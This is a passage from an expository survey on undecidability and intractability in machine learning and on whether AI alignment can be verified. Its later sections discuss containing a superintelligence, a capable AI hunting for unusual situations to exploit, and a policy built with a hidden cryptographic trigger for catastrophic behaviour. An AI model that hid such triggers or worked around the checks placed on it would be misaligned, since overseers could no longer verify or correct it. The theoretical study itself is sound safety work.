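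Software errors can make a theoretically sound method give wrong answers. In the competition, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect, another leading tool gave 94, and an unfinished one gave 955. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds at every step and its result can depend on the order of the additions. Ladner and colleagues used a single software version and processor type to check counterexamples, to make the results reproducible. They acknowledge that for inputs very close to a boundary, another implementation of the same network could give a different answer.

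## Can it be undecidable whether learning converges?

A verifier starts with a trained network, but we may also want guarantees about the learning process, such as that it will converge or that it will find an accurate network if one exists. Some of these properties are undecidable in general, and others cannot be determined from any finite amount of data.

### Learning in games

When several systems learn at once, each one's payoff depends on what the others do. The replicator dynamic is a standard model of this. Each player chooses actions at random and continuously adjusts their probabilities. If action i has probability xᵢ and currently pays uᵢ, and the player's current average payoff is ū, then xᵢ changes at the rate

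dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

Actions that pay more than the average therefore become more common.

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) prove in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* that a no-regret learning process in some two-player game simulates a universal Turing machine. The players' starting probabilities encode the machine's tape, and play later enters a certain region exactly when the machine halts with a certain output. So even for this one fixed game, no program can decide for every starting point whether play ever reaches a given region.

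The proof starts from earlier work on fluids, which produced a system of polynomial equations that simulates a universal machine by moving a point around a 17-dimensional sphere. Andrade and colleagues extend the equations to the surrounding 18-dimensional space so that other points move toward the sphere, then shift the system so that all coordinates are positive. An earlier theorem converts any such system into the replicator dynamic of some game. The game needs roughly one action for each distinct product of variables in the equations. Because the polynomials have degree 58, it may need up to 1.3 × 10^17 actions, though probably far fewer would be enough.

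In every such game, a player's average regret per unit of time is still guaranteed to shrink to zero. Regret is the total payoff that the best single action would have earned, minus what the player actually earned. Dividing the equation above by xᵢ shows that ln xᵢ changes at the rate uᵢ − ū, so the change in ln xᵢ over any period equals the player's regret relative to action i. Since a probability can't exceed 1, this regret can't exceed ln(1/p), where p is the starting value of xᵢ. For a player who starts with equal probabilities on 10^17 actions, the limit is about 39, however long the game lasts.

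Players can have low regret without their play converging. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who follow the replicator dynamic can circle around the equal mix forever, even though their regret stays bounded.

Andrade and colleagues also conclude that it is undecidable in general whether play converges to an equilibrium, reasoning that convergence is a special case of reaching a region. But a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable, and the regions in their proof represent halted computations, not equilibria. The proof therefore supports the claim about regions better than the claim about convergence.

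It also relies on exact real numbers, unlimited time and continuous adjustment. Real learners adjust in steps, as in the multiplicative weights algorithm, which is the stepwise version of the replicator dynamic. Each adjustment introduces a small error, and these errors can grow exponentially. Small enough adjustments keep the simulation accurate for any fixed number of machine steps, but this guarantee doesn't cover a machine that might run forever. Andrade and colleagues leave open whether multiplicative weights can simulate every Turing machine.

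### Learning rules that always reach equilibrium

A different learning rule might avoid the problem. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) describes rules that converge to an equilibrium in all non-degenerate games, which include almost all games. The simplest rule picks one equilibrium and moves straight toward it from any starting point.

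The difficulty is computing which way to move. Biggar and colleagues show that a fast program can check whether a given line contains an equilibrium of a two-player game and, if so, find one. If another fast program could compute the rule's direction at a single point, we could follow the line in that direction and quickly find an equilibrium. But finding equilibria is complete for the complexity class PPAD, and researchers believe no fast program can do it.

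Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule guaranteed to converge can take exponentially many steps to do so. If they are right, intractability rather than undecidability prevents players from learning equilibria.

### Training a single network

Ordinary training is simpler because it has only one loss to reduce. In gradient flow, the continuous version of gradient descent, the parameters always move in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The loss can only fall, so the parameters can't circle back to an earlier point as players in a game can.

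*SAD Neural Networks* (2025) proves a stronger result for "definable" networks, a broad class that includes those built from polynomials, exponentials and sigmoids. Under gradient flow, the parameters either converge to a point where the gradient is zero or grow without limit, and the loss approaches one of finitely many values. The parameters can grow without limit even when training succeeds. When a large enough network learns a nonlinear polynomial from enough data, the loss may get arbitrarily close to zero without ever reaching it, and the parameters keep growing as it falls. *On the gradient conjecture at infinity* (2026) shows that the direction of the parameter vector still converges when the parameters grow without limit, provided the activation and loss functions are also continuously differentiable. Neither result determines how long training takes or how low the final loss will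 be.

Real training moves in finite steps, and these steps can carry out computations. Welper (2020), in *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training*, adds layers to a network so that a form of gradient descent simulates a Turing machine step by step. Each state of the machine corresponds to a corner of a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. The slope of the loss at each corner moves the parameters to the corner for the next state. When the machine halts, the network takes its weights from the tape.

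Welper uses the construction to show that if any algorithm can find good weights for a network, then gradient descent on an extended version of the network can find them too. The extension needs fewer than 12 extra layers, whose width grows in proportion to the length of the tape. The construction does not make training undecidable, because it assumes a machine that always halts and uses a limited amount of tape. An unlimited tape would need infinitely many weights. The construction does suggest that there is no general shortcut for predicting the result of training, since the training run could be carrying out any computation of that size.

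Small changes in the settings can also change whether training converges. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, trained small networks with many combinations of settings, such as the learning rates of different layers, and mapped which runs converged and which diverged. The boundary between the two was fractal in every condition tested, with new detail at each magnification. Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, found similar patterns in a transformer with 95,973 parameters trained on Shakespeare, even between learning rates that differed by about 10^−11. A smooth boundary has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2. The boundaries had dimensions between 1.17 and 1.98 in Sohl-Dickstein's experiments and between 1.54 and 1.98 in Torkamandi's.

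Such boundaries don't require a complicated network. In *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, Liu (2024) added small ripples to a simple loss function. The boundary became fractal once the ripples were strong enough to make the function non-convex.

This makes training hard to predict near the boundary, but it doesn't make convergence undecidable. We can find out how a training run of a given length ends by running it, and a computer can represent only finitely many settings. Torkamandi also found a region where training converged reliably, so a developer can avoid much of the problem by staying away from the boundary.

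### Planning without seeing the state

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience which actions lead to reward. Suppose it already knows the exact probability of every outcome and has nothing left to learn. Choosing a plan can still be undecidable if the agent can't see which state it is in, as in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, prove that no program can decide, for every such environment, whether some plan of any length reaches a goal with more than a given probability. The problem remains undecidable even if the agent observes nothing and has to commit to a list of actions in advance. A program that tries longer and longer lists will eventually find a good one if one exists, but otherwise it will search forever.

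Very small environments are enough for undecidability. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, Rote constructs one with seven states and at most six actions. Only the probabilities of starting in each state vary.

Rote's proof uses the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle that no program can solve in general. There are several kinds of card, each with one word on top and one below, and an unlimited supply of each kind. The problem is to decide whether some row of cards spells the same string along the top and the bottom. The cards a/ab and ba/a, in that order, spell "aba" on both lines. In the planning problem, each action plays one card. The state probabilities encode both strings as decimal fractions, and the agent succeeds with probability above 1/7 exactly when the strings match.

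For the two-card solution above, the formulas in Rote's proof put the probability of success above 1/7 by less than 10^−19. Nobody would care about such a small difference in practice, but Madani and colleagues show that, as long as success counts equally whenever it comes, the problem is undecidable even if we accept approximate answers.

Discounting changes this. Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and each reward counts 1% less than the same reward one step earlier. The total is then at most 100, and everything after the first 459 steps adds less than 1. Trying all plans of 459 steps therefore finds a plan whose value is within 1 of the best. With two actions and no observations, there are about 10^138 of these plans, so this method is intractable, but it always finishes. Madani and colleagues show that it is still undecidable whether some plan's discounted value exceeds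 a given threshold.

Limiting the agent's memory can also make the question decidable. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) concerns whether an agent with a small memory can make its probability of reaching the goal as close to 1 as we like. Because this problem is NP-complete, it is decidable but probably intractable in the worst case.

### "Never enter the bad state"

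An agent usually has to learn how its environment works, which causes a different problem. Suppose it can see its state perfectly and its goal is never to enter some bad state. Engineers can write this goal in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "at the next step".

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, determine which of these goals allow a PAC guarantee. This guarantee requires the learner to produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of meeting the goal is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities. They prove that a goal allows such a guarantee exactly when a fixed number of steps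 is always enough to determine whether the agent has met it. "Avoid the bad state for 100 steps" meets this condition, but "never enter the bad state" and "eventually reach the goal" do not.

The proof uses two environments that are almost the same. In both, the agent starts in a neutral state and has two actions, A and B, which usually leave it there. In the first environment, A leads to a permanently safe state with a small probability p, and B leads to the bad state with the same probability. In the second, A and B are swapped.

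An agent that always chooses the right action never enters the bad state. One that always chooses the wrong action is certain to enter it eventually, however small p is. But until the agent has seen one of the rare transitions, it has no evidence about which action is which, so it can only guess. The chance of seeing no rare transition in N tries is (1 − p)^N, and a guess is wrong half the time. To keep the chance of failure below δ, the agent therefore needs at least

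N ≥ ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 5%, this is about 2,300 samples if p is one in a thousand, and 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples works for every environment.

Even a learner that could be any mathematical function, computable or not, would fail, because two different environments can produce the same data. In this respect the result resembles the theorem that a class of infinite VC dimension is not PAC learnable. As Yang, Littman and Carbin reduced p in tests of published algorithms, the algorithms needed more samples, as their result predicts.

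A finite horizon restores the guarantee. Suppose the agent only has to avoid the bad state for 1,000 steps, and we accept a 1% risk. If p is below one in 100,000, even the wrong action keeps the risk under 1%. If p is larger, about 230,000 samples are enough to find the right action with 95% confidence. The agent doesn't need to know p, because a transition too rare to find reliably with that many samples is also too rare to raise the risk over 1,000 steps above 1%.

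Discounting has a similar effect because events in the distant future count for almost nothing. Ordinary discounted rewards allow PAC guarantees, and Yang, Littman and Carbin conjecture that versions of temporal logic with a similar discount do too. Alternatively, an engineer who knows a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition can calculate how many samples are enough.

The finite-horizon and discounted guarantees are weaker than the original goal. If p is one in a billion, an agent that keeps choosing the wrong action will almost certainly avoid the bad state for 1,000 steps, but it has a 63% chance of entering it within a billion steps. A system that runs in many copies for years could take that many steps.

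### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

We have already seen classes of rules that are learnable in principle but not by any program. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, prove a related result about numerical accuracy. For some problems, an accurate and stable network exists, but no training algorithm can compute it. A network is stable if small changes in its input don't greatly change its output.

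The problems involve reconstructing a signal, such as a medical image, from fewer measurements than the signal has unknown values. Many signals fit the measurements, so a standard method looks for one that fits well and whose values have a small total size. The network has to output that signal. The training algorithm can read the measurements and the description of the measuring device to any desired accuracy, but never exactly.

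For every whole number K of at least 3, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, the preprint of the paper, describes a class of such problems with three properties:

- No algorithm can compute a network with K correct digits for every problem in the class. A randomized algorithm can't guarantee this with probability above 1/2.
- Some algorithm computes networks with K − 1 correct digits, but no fixed amount of training data is always enough.
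- Some algorithm computes networks with K − 2 correct digits from a fixed amount of training data, which can be as little as one item.

A simplified example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose the signal consists of two numbers, x and y, and the only measurement is ax + by = 1, where a and b are both very close to 1. We want the solution with the smallest |x| + |y|. If a is larger than b, that solution is approximately (1, 0), and if b is larger, it is approximately (0, 1).

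Now let a and b both be exactly 1. The algorithm has to stop reading, say after ten digits. Those digits would be equally good approximations if a were slightly larger, or if b were, so the algorithm must give the same answer in both cases. But no answer is within 0.7 of both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it is off by more than 0.7 in at least one case. Choosing between (1, 0) and (0, 1) at random succeeds only half the time.

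If a and b are never exactly equal, the algorithm can always find out which is larger by reading enough digits, but no fixed number of digits is enough for every input. If the two possible answers differ only in their third decimal place, an algorithm that only has to get two digits right doesn't need to tell them apart. The theorem combines all three situations in a single class of problems.

According to the preprint, the result holds even for a machine that can solve the halting problem. The example suggests that this is because the algorithm lacks information about the digits it hasn't read, which extra computing power can't supply. The theorem therefore depends on real-valued inputs that the algorithm can't read exactly, and on a worst case where a tiny change in those inputs changes the answer a lot. It also requires the output to be close to the exact minimizer. If we only wanted a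 small total size, either candidate in the example would do, because their totals are almost the same. This may not be acceptable for a medical image, because two candidates with almost the same total could look quite different.

Colbrook and colleagues also tested the theorem numerically, on signals with 20 unknown values and 19 measurements. They trained two kinds of network on 8,000 examples from classes built for different values of K. For K = 1, the errors were about 0.30 and 0.26, both above the target of 0.1. Making the inputs about a million times more precise did not reduce the errors. For K = 3, the errors were about 0.003, which is too large for K digits of accuracy but small enough for K − 1.

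They suggest that such barriers help explain why image-reconstruction networks are often unstable and sometimes add details that aren't there. The theorem doesn't prove this for any particular network, because it concerns specially constructed classes of problems.

Under extra conditions, an algorithm can compute a stable and accurate network. The main condition is that two clearly different signals of the expected kind never produce nearly the same measurements. Colbrook and colleagues prove that this holds with high probability for certain ways of sampling an image, including one that models MRI. Their algorithm then builds a network whose error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, down to a level that depends on measurement noise and on how far the signal departs from the expected kind.

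## Does Rice's theorem rule out verifying alignment?

Several papers conclude from results like these that nobody can verify that an advanced AI system is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. To make this precise, they assume that somebody has written down which behaviour counts as aligned. Alignment is then a nontrivial semantic property, so by Rice's theorem no program can decide it for every program. It is less clear what follows for any particular AI system.

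### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies this argument to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm humans. As in the proof of Rice's theorem, we could give it a program that runs some other program, which only computes, and then carries out a harmful action. The combined program does harm exactly when the other program halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

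To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate any Turing machine, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that its programming language includes a harmful action. They conclude that no program can both block such a machine whenever it would do harm and let it run otherwise. Engineers verify restricted kinds of program, such as train-scheduling software, but Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a machine with such restrictions couldn't help with problems like epidemics and poverty.

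*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with an explicit judge, a program that approves or rejects each output given the input. A system is aligned if the judge approves its output on every input. If a verifier V could decide this for every system, we could build a system that runs V on its own code. If V returns "aligned", the system produces an output that the judge rejects. If V returns "misaligned", the system produces only outputs that the judge approves. V is wrong about this system in both cases, so it can't decide alignment for every system.

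Melo and colleagues acknowledge that they are restating established theorems. They reach a more hopeful conclusion than Alfonseca and colleagues, and recommend building systems from parts proved to be aligned instead of checking arbitrary systems afterwards.

### A proof about one program

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge, 2021) points out that Rice's theorem only rules out a single procedure that works for all programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, anyone can verify a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, and engineers have proved that an entire operating system is correctly implemented.

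The system that defeats V also depends on V having only two possible answers. Suppose V always halts, is never wrong, and may return "unknown". We build a system that misbehaves only if V approves it. V can't approve this system, because its approval would then be wrong. So the system behaves well on every input, which means V can't reject it either and must return "unknown". This isn't a contradiction, because V is allowed to leave an aligned system unapproved. The same argument proves that the system is aligned, assuming V is never wrong, so a different verifier could approve it.

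Any such verifier must return "unknown" for infinitely many programs. If there were only finitely many, adding a table of their correct answers would give a verifier that decides every case, which Rice's theorem rules out. How much this matters in practice depends on whether the systems people want to build are among the unknown cases.

Alfonseca and colleagues would expect a superintelligence to be among them, because it can run arbitrary programs. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that can't. This reply is weaker for today's AI agents, which routinely write and run new code. But a system that runs arbitrary programs can still have provable safety properties. A program that simulates any Turing machine it is given and then discards the result does no harm, whatever it simulates. More usefully, if a sandbox gives the programs inside it no network access, one proof about the sandbox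 covers all of them.

The undecidability argument works only if the result of an arbitrary computation can lead to the harmful action, and a designer can remove that path. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) compares this approach to the type systems of programming languages, which restrict how programs are written so that specific properties become decidable. The restriction also prevents useful actions. For example, an agent without network access can't book a flight.

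### Systems that always halt

Melo and colleagues propose that AI systems should be guaranteed to halt. Feed-forward networks already meet this requirement because they perform a fixed number of operations. If a network's input has L bits, we can run it on all 2^L inputs and give each output to the judge. This makes alignment decidable, but checking every 100-bit input at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

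They therefore suggest running the judge while the system is in use. Whenever the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a harmless one that the judge accepts. The combined system is then aligned by construction, by the judge's standard, and nobody has to verify the network. The remaining difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people want.

An agent that calls a model in a loop may run forever, even if each call halts. Melo and colleagues suggest either a step counter that eventually forces the agent into a final state or a penalty for running time that eventually exceeds any possible reward. The counter is safer, because the penalty guarantees halting only if the agent maximizes the reward minus the penalty. Whether a trained system pursues its stated objective is part of the alignment problem.

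They also write that deciding whether a system halts makes its other properties decidable. This is not true in general. For any program M, we can build a system that, on input n, runs M for n steps, then outputs something forbidden if M has halted and something harmless otherwise. This system halts on every input, but it is aligned exactly when M never halts. Alignment is therefore undecidable for systems of this kind.

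A fixed limit on the number of steps does solve the undecidability problem. A system that always stops within a million steps can read at most a million symbols, so there are only finitely many inputs to check. Halting makes it possible in principle to find out whether a system is aligned but, as Melo and colleagues emphasize, doesn't make it aligned.

### Finite memory

One might object that none of these undecidability results applies to real computers, because every real computer is finite. Like the fixed-precision networks discussed earlier, a computer with M bits of memory and no outside input must halt or repeat a state within 2^M steps, so one could learn everything it will ever do by running a copy for that long.

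Melo and colleagues reply that checking one computer takes a much larger one, which would need checking by an even larger one, and so on. But for this kind of check, time is a bigger problem than size. The checking computer needs only about twice the memory, enough for a copy of the M bits and a counter of about M bits, but it may have to run for 2^M steps. With 80 bits, there are about 10^24 states, and a machine that checked 10^18 of them per second would finish in two weeks. With a million bits (125 kilobytes), there are about 10^301,030 states. Melo and colleagues use the same two sizes to argue that engineers should limit a system to a number of states that a computer can go through in practice.

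A proof can avoid this search by using the structure of the program. For instance, we can see that a ten-line program never prints "yes" even if we don't know how much memory it runs on. The final checker also doesn't have to be larger than the system. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a 300-line proof checker for the Metamath language that can check any proof in ZFC.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that society should insist on proofs of safety. Since computers have finitely many states, they reason, a safety property that has no proof must be possible to violate, and a powerful AI may find out how. They derive this from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. For a fully specified machine with M bits of memory, a record of an exhaustive check would itself be a proof, but it could have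 2^M steps. If people search for a proof and don't find one, the system may be unsafe, or the shortest proof of its safety may be too long to write down.

### Sound, complete and fast

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Ayushi Agarwal (2026) asks which combinations of guarantees are possible, rather than whether verification is possible at all. (She is not the Agarwal of the papers on computable learners.) A verifier is sound if it never approves a misaligned system, complete if it approves every aligned one, and tractable if it runs in time polynomial in the system's size. Agarwal argues that no verifier can be all three.

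A verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed. One that approves everything is complete and fast, but it also approves misaligned systems. Bound propagation is sound and fast, but fails to approve some aligned systems. Exact methods for ReLU networks are sound and complete, but can take exponential time.

Agarwal gives two theorems, each meant to rule out having all three. The first, the "semantic barrier", combines known results. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so a sound and complete verifier can't run in polynomial time unless P = NP. For Turing-complete systems, Rice's theorem rules out such a verifier altogether. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have limited context windows and finite precision, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

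The second theorem, the "statistical barrier", is meant to hold even for a verifier that has unlimited computing power but can test only finitely many inputs. Agarwal's example is a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the interval, which means θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tests no input in that range gets the same outputs from both. If it approves both, it is unsound, and if it rejects both, it is incomplete.

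But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, not just its outputs. In this example, a single number, θ, describes the system. A verifier can compare θ with 0.05 without running any tests, and this check is sound, complete and fast. The proof therefore works only for verifiers that can't inspect the system.

A verifier limited to tests can still do well if it knows what counts as aligned. A single test at 0.05 returns 1 exactly when θ is below 0.05, so the verifier can approve every aligned system except the one with θ equal to 0.05. Agarwal also proves that a sound verifier with n tests must reject all the aligned systems in some interval of θ of length at least 1/(2(n + 1)). The single-test solution doesn't contradict this result, because the proof sets the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the verifier has chosen its tests.

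The trilemma still holds if P ≠ NP, because the first theorem is enough to establish it. "A sound and complete verifier can't be fast" and "a sound and fast verifier can't be complete" are logically the same claim. However, Agarwal also claims that the statistical barrier would remain if P = NP, which is wrong for a verifier that can read the weights. If P = NP, such a verifier could quickly decide whether a ReLU network satisfies any given linear specification on a box of inputs.

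The statistical barrier does apply to outside auditors who can only send a model inputs and look at its outputs. As *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) explains, some simple questions about a black-box function of n bits, such as whether it ever outputs 1, take 2^n queries. If we have a circuit that computes the function, asking whether it ever outputs 1 is the circuit satisfiability problem. Most researchers believe this also takes exponential time in the worst case, but particular circuits can be easy to check.

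Agarwal also tested a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere on a certain square. A verifier that passed intervals through the network could prove this for boxes covering up to 49% of the square, but returned "inconclusive" for boxes covering 64% or more. This failure is more likely due to loose interval bounds, as in the earlier example with two units, than to the statistical barrier, which Agarwal says predicts this gap. The 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 regions, and linear programming could check each one exactly in very little time.

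### All finite structures at once

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that the safety of one fixed finite system is decidable, but argues that finiteness doesn't make alignment verifiable. The argument uses a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

A finite structure is a finite set of objects with some relations between them, such as a set of computers and a record of which ones are connected. A first-order sentence is a claim about the objects, for example that every computer is connected to some other. We can decide whether such a sentence is true in one finite structure by checking all the objects. Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can decide whether a sentence is true in every finite structure, or even list all the sentences that are.

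The proof represents the run of a Turing machine as a grid, with a row for each step and a column for each tape cell. A first-order sentence can require that the first row shows the starting tape, that each row follows from the one before by the machine's instructions, and that the machine halts in some row. If the machine halts, its run gives a finite structure in which the sentence is true. If it never halts, the sentence is false in every finite structure, so its negation is true in all of them. A program that could list every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore eventually list that negation if the machine never halts. Running the machine alongside this program would solve the halting problem.

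Gumbau Mezquita treats the structures as possible hardware configurations and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. But a developer needs a guarantee only for one configuration, or for all those up to some size, and there are finitely many of these. Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no single method can settle every sentence about all finite structures, just as Rice's theorem implies that no single method can settle every program. Some of these sentences can still be proved. For example, a short induction proves that every non-empty finite linear order has a last element.

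Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking even a fixed structure can be PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Strictly speaking, hardness, like undecidability, is a property of an infinite family of questions, so a single structure can't have it. The result limits methods that must work for all structures and specifications. A single finite problem can still be too large to search, and Gumbau Mezquita's example is chess, which has about 10^44 positions.

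### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita wants a guarantee that covers all configurations because a system that rewrites its own code might turn into any of a huge range of programs. The paper introduces an update rule that turns each program into its next version. The rule must depend only on what the program computes, and it must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Given these two conditions and one more, no program can decide, for every starting program, whether the update leaves its safety unchanged, meaning that the two versions are both safe or both unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem, because "the update leaves its safety unchanged" is itself a semantic property.

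Gumbau Mezquita concludes that, even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be. This doesn't follow, and the paper's own example of an update rule contradicts it. In that example, "safe" means halting on every input, and the update keeps the program's answer to input 0 but makes it loop on everything else. The next version is never safe, so if we know the current version is safe, we know the update makes it unsafe. Whether the update changes the program's safety is undecidable only because we may not know whether the current version is safe.

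Some other update rules do have the problem. Suppose "safe" means returning 0 on input 0, and each new version handles every input n as the old one handled n + 1. The new version is then safe exactly when the old one returns 0 on input 1. Knowing that the old version is safe doesn't tell us whether it does, and no program can determine this for every starting program.

The paper also concludes that a system can be certified to remain safe only once it has stopped changing what it computes. But suppose that version n answers every question with 2n. The system changes with every update, yet its answers are always even. A more realistic update rule would install a new version only if a fixed, sound checker accepted a proof that it was safe, and would otherwise keep the old version. No safe program could then become unsafe, so the theorem would not apply. (Whether a system can trust a successor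 that reasons in the same way is a separate problem, related to Löb's theorem.)

Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that restricting the update rule avoids the theorem but reduces the capacity for self-improvement. Gumbau Mezquita also writes that the paper's theorems don't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe, and that whether a particular system ever goes wrong undetected is an empirical question.

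### Worst-case inputs and worst-case systems

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues from intractability instead of undecidability. Yao encodes logical formulas as policies, much as the earlier proof encoded logic puzzles as networks, to show that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete.

Yao extends this to verifiers that tolerate a small error rate, but only if the tolerance is below the smallest nonzero error rate a policy can have. With 30 input bits and all inputs equally likely, that rate is 2^−30, slightly less than one in a billion. Yao suggests one in a billion as the standard for high-stakes systems and claims that verifying to this standard is intractable for complex enough systems. The theorem doesn't support this claim, because the range of tolerances it covers shrinks as the number of input bits grows.

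Yao answers the objection that worst cases may be rare in practice by arguing that a capable AI will search for unusual situations to exploit, and that a single failure could be catastrophic. This is a good reason to want a guarantee that covers every input, but the complexity result is about worst-case systems. It shows that no fast verifier can handle every policy somebody might construct, including policies that encode logic puzzles. A developer who finds a system too hard to verify can discard it and build a different one.

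The two kinds of worst case occur together if the system's builder wants to hide something. Yao describes a policy that behaves catastrophically only on inputs that depend on a secret cryptographic key, so finding the fault is as hard as breaking the cryptography. A sound verifier would refuse to approve this policy, but it would also refuse any harmless policy it couldn't distinguish from this one.

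The November position paper *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses the results of Agarwal, Yao and others to argue that alignment can't be guaranteed in general. Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify, but thinks worst-case analysis is appropriate for anyone who wants a general guarantee. On this reading, the results rule out a general procedure for certifying AI systems in open-ended use, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests.

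The arguments do establish that no checker can return the right verdict for every possible system. A regulator that had to assess any program a company submitted therefore could not promise to approve every safe program and reject every unsafe one. It could instead require each company to submit a proof of safety with its program, and reject any program whose proof failed the check. It would then reject some safe programs because nobody had found a proof for them.

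## Can one particular system's safety be unprovable?

Some safe programs, including some that are easy to describe, can't be proved safe in ZFC, so a regulator who demands such a proof for every program will reject them. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, not from Rice's theorem, which concerns what one checker can do for all programs.

### A program that looks for a contradiction

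Suppose we add one step to a program that answers questions harmlessly. Before answering its nth question, the program checks whether the nth string of symbols, counting from the shortest, is a valid ZFC proof that 0 = 1. If so, it does something harmful. Otherwise, it answers as usual.

The modified program is safe exactly when ZFC is consistent, and ZFC can prove this equivalence. As with Caro's class of rules, if ZFC could prove the program safe, it could also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is also sound for arithmetic, it can't prove the program unsafe either. Adding the continuum hypothesis wouldn't help, because the program's safety is a claim about whole numbers, and the hypothesis doesn't make any new claims of that kind provable.

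bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes a stranger machine, which stops if it finds a proof that it never stops. The corresponding AI system would search for a ZFC proof of its own safety and misbehave on finding one. If it ever misbehaved, ZFC would prove that it never does (by the proof it found) and that it does (by a record of the run). So if ZFC is consistent, the system is safe and ZFC can't prove it.

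### From 7,910 states to 215

Researchers measure the size of such programs by writing them as Turing machines that use two symbols and start on a blank tape, then counting the states. Each state has two rules, one for each symbol the machine might read. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built a machine with 7,910 states that ZFC cannot prove runs forever. It searches for a counterexample to a statement by Harvey Friedman, who has not published a proof that the statement is independent. Later machines avoid the need for that proof by searching for a contradiction directly. Stefan O'Rear reduced one to 748 states within the month, and Andrew Wade reached 432 in August 2025.

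BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists four more records between 11 and 21 October 2026, ending with Vladimir Reshetnikov's 215-state machine, whose rules would fit in about 500 bytes. Two of the four discoverers used ChatGPT, and AI models helped write computer-checked proofs for the last three machines. These proofs are an improvement. Ligocki and House warn that nobody had formally verified the machines down to 432 states, so those machines could contain small bugs.

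Part of the saving comes from searching for contradictions in a simpler theory. Ligocki and House explain that Wade's machine leaves out the axiom of choice and the axiom of regularity, which forbids sets that contain themselves. The remaining axioms describe a smaller universe of sets in which both omitted axioms hold. Restricting every step of a proof to that universe turns any contradiction in ZFC into a contradiction in the simpler theory. The theory behind the 230-state machine appears to need only one axiom scheme, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account.

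Briggs, Deka and colleagues (2025) settled the halting question for every machine with only five states, by enumerating 181,385,789 machines and proving whether each one halts. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps, so a five-state machine still running after that will run forever. ZFC can't prove the corresponding maximum for 215 states. If it could, simulating Reshetnikov's machine for that many steps would complete a ZFC proof that the machine runs forever.

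The smallest machine whose halting ZFC cannot settle therefore has between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that the busy beaver numbers, which give the longest halting run for each number of states, become independent of ZFC by 20 states. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, he considers lowering the 20 to 7, 8 or 9.

### When "never" is independent, it is true

If a program ever does X, it does so after finitely many steps. As with halting, a record of those steps is a proof that the program does X, even in theories much weaker than ZFC. So if ZFC can neither prove nor disprove that a program never does X, the program never does X and is safe in this sense.

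But the auditor can't prove the independence in ZFC alone. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so a proof that ZFC leaves any claim unsettled is also a proof that ZFC is consistent.

Claims that something eventually happens behave differently. Suppose a system must eventually answer every request. If it fails on some request, it keeps running without answering, and no finite record proves that it never will. We therefore can't tell from independence whether the system meets the requirement.

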